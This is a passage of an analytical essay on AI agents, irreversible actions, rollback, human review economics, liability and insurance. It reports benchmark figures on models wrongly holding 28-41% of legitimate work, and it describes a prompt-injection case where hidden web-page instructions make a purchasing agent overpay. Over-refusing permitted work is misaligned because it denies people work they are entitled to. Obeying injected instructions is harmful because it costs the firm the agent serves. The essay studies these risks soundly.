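These results show a weakness in the proof for STRATUS, which assumes that no other agent is making changes during a repair. Two of STRATUS's own agents can take turns, but the people and other programs that share a company's systems keep making changes while an agent works. A simple rollback erases their later changes along with the mistake, so it destroys more of their work the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

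Even a single command on one computer can be reversible only in some circumstances. The researchers typed drafts into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some cases, and software that relied on the label would either interrupt the user unnecessarily or sometimes lose a draft.

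### What stays outside the checkpoint

The security company Rubrik sells a rewind function that restores files, databases and settings after an agent's mistake. Rubrik has a commercial interest in making rollback sound complete, but its general manager of AI, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and actions beyond a company's own systems are harder to undo. Similarly, AgentRewind restores the files in the working folder but cannot reverse network requests or changes at an outside service.

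A rollback can also cause an outside action to happen twice. AgentRewind restores the work done before a checkpoint from a log, without running the commands again, so an order that the agent placed before the checkpoint does not go out a second time. If the agent ordered parts after the checkpoint, however, the supplier still has the order but the restored context contains no record of it. The agent may well order the parts again unless its note mentions that they are on their way.

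This complicates the rule that an agent should keep its lessons and forget what it used to have. After a rollback in a simulator, the agent can assume that the thermometer is back in the kitchen, but a rollback in a real office does not stop parts that are already on their way. The agent's memory therefore needs a list of outside effects that survives every rollback. *Can You Undo It?* reports that ACRFence, a system by Zheng and colleagues (2026), records irreversible effects and uses that record to restrict what an agent may retry.

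Many payment services prevent duplicate payments by letting a program attach a unique key to a request and ignoring a second request with the same key. This works when an ordinary program resends exactly what it sent before. But after a rollback, a language model writes a new request, which may have a new key or a slightly different amount, so the payment service may not recognize it as a repeat.

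It is often better to leave the irreversible step until last. In the retry formula, an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and carries an expected irreversible loss of qL, so a finished task costs (c + qL)/p. If all the irreversible risk lies in one final step, and the agent takes that step only after a reliable check has passed the rest of the work, the cost falls to

c/p + qL.

With c and qL both at $1 and an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, a check before the irreversible step cuts the cost from $40 to $21, and the irreversible part of it from $20 to $1. Cheap retries usually multiply the chances of a rare loss, but with the check, failed attempts use computing and never reach the dangerous step.

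Zhai and colleagues likewise recommend rearranging work to postpone irreversible steps. This is not always possible. For example, an agent negotiating a price has to send its first offer before it can know whether the deal will succeed.

### Can a model decide when to stop?

When an agent reaches an irreversible step, a person or a program has to decide whether the agent may take it. Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, tested how well language models make that decision. They wrote 106 workplace scenarios, each describing a user's request, an agent's proposed action and the available evidence. The model has to either let the action proceed, which is correct in 56 scenarios, or hold it for review, which is correct in the other 50.

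Across 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings, the models held 28.1% of the work that should have gone ahead but allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe actions.

Many scenarios come in pairs. One scenario is based on Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that calculated welfare debts unlawfully. An agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people, although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the action. In the companion scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, for A$2,840, and signed checks confirm the legal authority, the person's eligibility and due process. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations also held this notice.

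The models got 98.5% of the scenarios based on public incidents right, but 63.8% of the companion scenarios, in which the evidence was reversed. They may have been reacting to the resemblance to those incidents instead of the evidence. However, Serdar and Mertayak set the right answers themselves. When they used the majority view of three other people instead, the gap shrank from about 35 points to about four.

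The overall imbalance is more robust. Measured against the three raters' answers, the models wrongly held 41.1% of acceptable work and wrongly allowed 0.36% of unsafe actions. Without the 17 scenarios in which the test software had added a warning by matching keywords, the rates were 19.4% and 1.25%.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly held 14.3% of acceptable work with minimal reasoning and 30.4% with high reasoning.

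The 1.0% figure offers limited reassurance because it rests on 50 unsafe scenarios, 24 of which came from public incidents that may have been in the models' training data. Serdar and Mertayak also could not rule out that they had made the acceptable actions harder to judge than the unsafe ones. The models only read descriptions, whereas an agent at work has to find the evidence itself. Anthropic's permission classifier erred in the other direction, missing 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocking 0.4% of ordinary ones. The two results are compatible because most ordinary actions look harmless, while Serdar and Mertayak wrote many of their acceptable ones to look alarming.

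Over-caution also affects the person who reviews the actions a model holds. If 1% of proposed actions are unsafe and a model errs at the SteerBench-Work rates, then out of 1,000 actions it holds about 278 safe ones and nearly all of the ten unsafe ones. The reviewer sees about 288 actions instead of 1,000, but about 97% of them are safe, roughly the share of permission requests that Claude Code users accept. A reviewer in the habit of approving requests could let through the unsafe actions that the model caught.

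## Who checks the work and who pays for the rare loss

Most of what a reviewer sees is harmless, so most of the money an organisation spends on review prevents nothing. The amount of review worth paying for depends on how much harm an unreviewed action does, but the amount an organisation pays for also depends on who suffers that harm.

### How much to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the choice as a problem of keeping costs down. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that run without review, r the cost of a review and h the average harm from an unreviewed action. Errors can also spread, because an agent may build on an earlier mistake that nobody caught. The book allows for this by multiplying the harm by 1 + ba, where b measures how far errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

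T = (1 − a)r + ah(1 + ba) = r − (r − h)a + bha².

The slope of this curve is −(r − h) + 2bha. The cost is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

a = (r − h)/(2bh).

With b at 1.5, an organisation should leave 8% of actions unreviewed if h is 80% of the cost of a review (r), and 78% if h is 30% of it. (The book describes the lower ratio as a third, but that would give 67%.) If h is at least as high as r, the organisation should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues add that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread, but their formula does not support this, because reviewing nothing is the cheapest choice once h falls below r/(1 + 2b), which is a quarter of the cost of a review when b is 1.5.

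In the book's example of a spreading error, a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within the limit, yet the firm could overpay by more than 300,000 rupees in total. A weekly review would have stopped this much sooner, so b depends partly on how often someone reviews the orders.

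A weakness of the formula is that h is an average, so it can fall sharply while a rare disaster stays as likely as before. In the example below, a review costs $5, and an unreviewed action has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing an irreversible $100,000 loss. Better backups reduce only the recoverable harm.

| | Before better backups | After better backups |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable harm per unreviewed action | $3.50 | $1.00 |
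| Irreversible loss per unreviewed action | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Best share to leave unreviewed | 8% | 78% |
| Total cost per action | $4.96 | $3.64 |
| Irreversible loss per action, averaged over all actions | $0.05 | $0.84 |

The first two rows leave out the spread of errors, and the last two include it. A firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a year would save about $132,000 a year after counting the irreversible losses. But it should expect a $100,000 loss about once every 14 months instead of once every 21 years. The backups made it sensible to review less, but less review exposed the firm to a risk that the backups do not cover.

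The firm could do better by reviewing only the dangerous actions. If 1% of actions carry all the irreversible risk, each of them has an expected irreversible loss of $50, far more than a review costs. The other 99% cause only $1 of recoverable harm each, too little to justify a review. Reviewing only the 1% lowers the total cost to about $2.53 per action and removes the irreversible loss, if the reviewers catch every mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise conclude that an organisation needs a separate level of autonomy for each class of action.

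Reviewers will probably miss some losses. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, a $5 review of a $50 risk would still prevent $6.80 in losses on average, but most of the risk would remain.

Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated h or b for a working agent. They suggest readers log an agent's actions for a week and count how many cause harm. That would give a reasonable estimate of the rate of everyday mistakes, but a week is far too short to measure a 1 in 200,000 risk.

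### When an employee decides how carefully to check

The formula assumes that whoever chooses the amount of review also bears the harm. At work, an employee often makes the choice while the employer bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

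In the paper's worked example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so a success is worth 14 more than a failure. Because an unchecked AI result is 10 percentage points less likely to be right than the worker's own, relying on it lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will therefore delegate without checking whenever the effort saved is worth more than 1.4.

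The employer has more at stake than the worker. It gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so the same drop in accuracy lowers its expected payoff by 2.6. It also benefits from only 30% of the effort the worker saves. Delegation can therefore be good for the worker and bad for the employer, even if the worker correctly judges how good the AI is.

If delegating one task in ten makes the worker slightly better off, delegating all ten brings ten times the gain. The worker therefore delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny change can cause a switch from one to the other. The table applies the example's numbers to three such changes.

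| What changes | Effort to do the task by hand | Worker's choice | Success rate | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the AI costs the worker 0 instead of 1 | 2 | From manual work to unchecked delegation | 75% to 65% | 6.9 to 4.9 |
| The AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70% | 1 | From manual work to unchecked delegation | 75% to 70% | 7.2 to 6.2 |
| The worker becomes slightly better at spotting errors | 1.25 | From manual work to light checking | 75% to 71% | 7.1 to 6.2 |

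The first change most resembles a fall in the cost of an attempt. The AI is no less accurate than before, but it has become cheap enough that the worker stops doing the task by hand, and the employer gets worse results. In the last case, checking has just become good enough to make delegation attractive to the worker, but it still catches only about a fifth of the AI's errors.

All three examples depend on the AI being less accurate than the worker. When the AI is at least as accurate, as it is on a growing number of tasks, the employer gains in this model even if nobody checks the work. But the model treats every failure as equally bad. An agent that fails less often than a person could still cost the employer more if one of its failures destroys a database.

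The jumps also depend on assuming that each delegated task is worth as much to the worker as the last. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the worker delegates more, the switch becomes gradual, although some workers still delegate too much. Workers across a firm would also switch at different times, but a change that affects everyone on the same day, such as a new default setting, could still make many of them switch at once.

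Huang and colleagues also use a set of chest X-ray diagnoses to show how real data could supply the model's numbers. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone (44.7%). With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 right (39.5%) and spent about a third less time on each case. This fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper does not present the exercise as a test of the model.

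One proposed remedy is to pay workers for checking. In the example, a reward that covers a fifth of the cost of checking lowers by a fifth the skill level at which checking becomes worthwhile. This works only if the employer can observe real effort. Employers can easily count how many requests a worker approved, but they have a much harder time telling whether the worker read them, so a badly designed reward would produce more approvals without more careful reading.

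### Why firms may deploy work they cannot afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They write the second as

cost of verifying = wage × time until the outcome is known / experience.

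An error in a program may show up in milliseconds, but it can take years to learn whether an investment was wise. The delay matters even if checking is quick, because the person who approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experts can often predict the outcome, but they charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification gets more expensive.

A firm uses agents for a task when they cost less than a person. It can afford to check their work when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. As computing gets cheaper, agents take over more tasks, but the outcomes take as long to appear as before. If people can afford to check 60% of tasks, and those are as easy to automate as the rest, then 16% of all tasks are automated but too expensive to check when agents do 40% of the work. That share rises to 36% when agents do 90% of the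 work.

Slow feedback also makes an undo option less useful. Railway lets customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours, which doesn't help a customer who only discovers the loss during next year's audit. The tasks that are hardest to verify in this model are therefore often those where nobody finds a mistake until it is too late to undo it.

Firms deploy unchecked work because they do not pay for all the harm it causes. A check that costs $5 and prevents an average of $10 in harm is worth doing, but a firm that would pay for only 20% of that harm saves just $2 by checking. It therefore skips the check, and others bear the remaining $8. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms also spend too little on verification because competitors can use the resulting tools and knowledge for free.

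Catalini and colleagues assume much of this. They do not measure either cost curve, and they take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that people do less routine work as agents do more, and that juniors who miss this work never gain the experience they need to check it. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's article for MIT's business school, cites as supporting evidence a fall of about 16% in the employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with fewer juniors gaining experience, but it does not show that anyone has become worse at checking.

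The most important assumption here is that verification depends on scarce human time. Catalini and colleagues call it an illusion that AI can take over the checking, because a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will miss the same errors. Evidence from coding is more encouraging, since Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most human testers approved. But obviously dangerous commands are fairly easy to catch, and shared blind spots would matter more for subtle mistakes. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for these shared errors but do not estimate how large it should be.

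Catalini and colleagues also recognise that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. Their argument is strongest for work with slow, ambiguous outcomes and little liability, and weakest for work that a program can test immediately.

### Does easy recovery make developers less careful?

In these models, people check less because checking takes a lot of effort or because someone else bears the harm. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) suggests that being able to undo mistakes could itself weaken the checks.

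Bhatia and Neuman mainly worry that security systems protect data but leave the user to deal with the consequences. In their example, an assistant agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor rightly stops the transaction, but the user loses both the deposit and the flat. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want each permission to include instructions for compensating the user if something goes wrong, which would still apply when another company's agent takes over the work.

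Bhatia and Neuman also warn that being able to reverse an agent's wrong guesses easily can create moral hazard. An agent has to decide how confident it must be about what the user wants before it acts without asking. Users dislike constant questions, so a developer has a reason to set the required confidence low, and easy reversal weakens the reason to set it high. The developer gains a smoother product while others pay for the failures and the repairs.

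Some of this lowering would be sensible. Suppose a question costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention, a wrong guess costs $10 to fix, and one wrong guess in 1,000 also causes an irreversible loss of $5,000. A wrong guess then costs $15 on average, so the agent should ask unless it is about 97% sure. If better recovery cuts the repair cost to $1, the average falls to $6 and the agent should ask unless it is about 92% sure. A developer who ignores the irreversible loss would have the agent ask only when it is less than 50% sure. Better recovery justifies the drop from 97% to 92%, but the rest comes from leaving out a loss that somebody else will bear.

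To discourage this, Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback leave a permanent mark on the record of the agent that caused it, even if the rollback restored everything. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses.

Aviation reporting works partly because people who report their own mistakes get some protection from punishment. Under the proposal, if each rollback damages an agent's reputation, its developer has a reason to avoid rollbacks or hide them. An agent that catches its own errors would also look less reliable than one whose errors go unnoticed. Rollbacks can also happen because a user changes their mind. A fairer record would count rollbacks per action, note their cause and give more weight to those in which the agent came close to doing permanent damage.

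Bhatia and Neuman call the moral hazard an "architectural hypothesis" and acknowledge that nobody has measured it in working systems. They note that researchers still disagree about risk compensation in driving, where the idea has a much longer history. Riskier driving does not seem to have cancelled much of the benefit of seat belts, so there is no reason to assume that developers' carelessness will cancel most of the benefit of rollback.

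Recovery also reduces the loss from most mistakes, so it can make a system safer overall even if developers become somewhat less careful. It doesn't reduce the loss from mistakes that cause irreversible harm.

Recovery also produces useful information. A firm that has never had a disaster knows very little about its chance of one, but a firm with 200 rollbacks in a year can see which actions went wrong and how close each came to causing permanent damage. It could then tighten its checks on the actions that caused the most trouble. So whether recovery leads to more or less care depends partly on whether anybody reads the record of rollbacks. Bhatia and Neuman call recovery mechanisms absolutely necessary.

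### What contracts and courts do with the loss

Contracts usually leave the loss with the person or firm that uses the agent. Robinhood's customers, for example, accept all the risk of their agents' orders. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid them over the past year. If a customer pays $12,000 a year and the supplier's agent destroys data worth $100,000, the customer would bear at least $88,000 under such a limit. Because the supplier would owe at most $12,000, it has less direct financial reason to prevent the loss than the customer does, although it also has a reputation to protect.

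A contract between a firm and its supplier does not bind outsiders. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed by its chatbot about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for what it said. A firm that lets an agent deal with customers should therefore expect to be held responsible for what the agent tells them.

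Product liability law offers businesses less help. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims for destroyed data, but only by individuals and only for data not used for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position, which lost its live database for a weekend, could not claim under it.

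Responsibility is harder to assign when agents pass work to one another. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the user intended, a chain of ten handovers loses about 26%. The 3% is an illustration, but the calculation shows how a serious error could build up without any one company making a large mistake. Bhatia and Neuman leave open who would be legally responsible for carrying out a remedy if the user's agent issued the permission and another company's agent caused the failure.

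### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Until recently, many businesses could hope that their existing insurance would pay for harm caused by AI, because the policies did not mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the early years of hacking, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered losses they had never priced. Insurers responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

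In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) from a firm's general liability policy.
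- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm that arises out of generative AI. The definition covers any trained model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code, so it would include the models behind most agents. The exclusions affect a firm only if its insurer adds them to the policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and professional policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services.

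For a deleted database, a professional or cyber policy is likely to matter more than a general liability policy. Standard American general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so insurers would often refuse such a claim even without an AI exclusion. The new exclusions make a bigger difference when an agent's mistake injures somebody or damages a building.

Insurers worry about many claims arriving together. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire production run, turning one defect into thousands of identical claims. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, with more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the losses come from the same fault in a shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years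 out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Both cases average $1 million a year, but a small insurer could survive only if the losses were independent.

The phrase "arising out of" is likely to cause disputes. In one of Amazon's outages, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki. If a policy excludes AI, the insurer could blame the tool for such a loss, while the firm could call it human error and blame the engineer or whoever failed to update the wiki. Both have a financial reason to do so, which could make public records of what agents have done less reliable.

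John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad AI exclusions and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policies that do not mention AI could also leave customers with disputed claims, and that the market has no clear standard yet.

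An insurance exclusion leaves the rare loss with the firm that chose how much autonomy to allow, which should make the firm more careful, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Lucas warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked their cover. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured has as little reason to be careful as an insured one, and it also has to pay for the loss.

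### Insurance that comes with monitoring

Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell agents' work with a promise to pay if it goes wrong, which they call liability as a service. A company that makes this promise has a reason to check the work, since it pays for the mistakes it misses. It also needs enough money to cover them, so Catalini and colleagues think a few large firms could dominate the business.

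Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, similarly plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It has raised $10 million. Even if all of that money could go to claims, it would cover only 100 losses of $100,000, and a fault in one popular model could cause that many in a day. Such a business would need much more capital, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or strict limits on each claim.

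Insurers could also encourage better backups by charging each firm according to its expected loss, which would give the firm a strong reason to keep its backups where an agent cannot delete them. But to set that price, insurers need to know how often agents cause irreversible losses, and they have little history to learn from.

### Rules that take reversibility into account

The law limits autonomy for some actions regardless of the costs. For example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for instance when the person has given explicit consent, although the person can then still ask for a human to intervene. Darapaneni and colleagues cite Article 22 but treat it as requiring human review of every decision with legal effects, without exceptions.

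Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary but deals with reversibility more directly. It includes the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors organisations should consider when assessing risk. It also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, including before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The cost formula leads to a similar policy once an organisation separates dangerous actions from the rest.

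Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is less specific. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it would not apply to most coding or office agents. It requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the people overseeing the system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. The article does not set a stricter rule for irreversible actions, which people can prevent only by intervening before the agent acts.

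Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. This is sensible, but awareness may not be enough, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused. An organisation could meet a requirement for human approval by showing that somebody clicked "approve" before every payment and deletion, and still have almost no protection against the rare one that should have been stopped.
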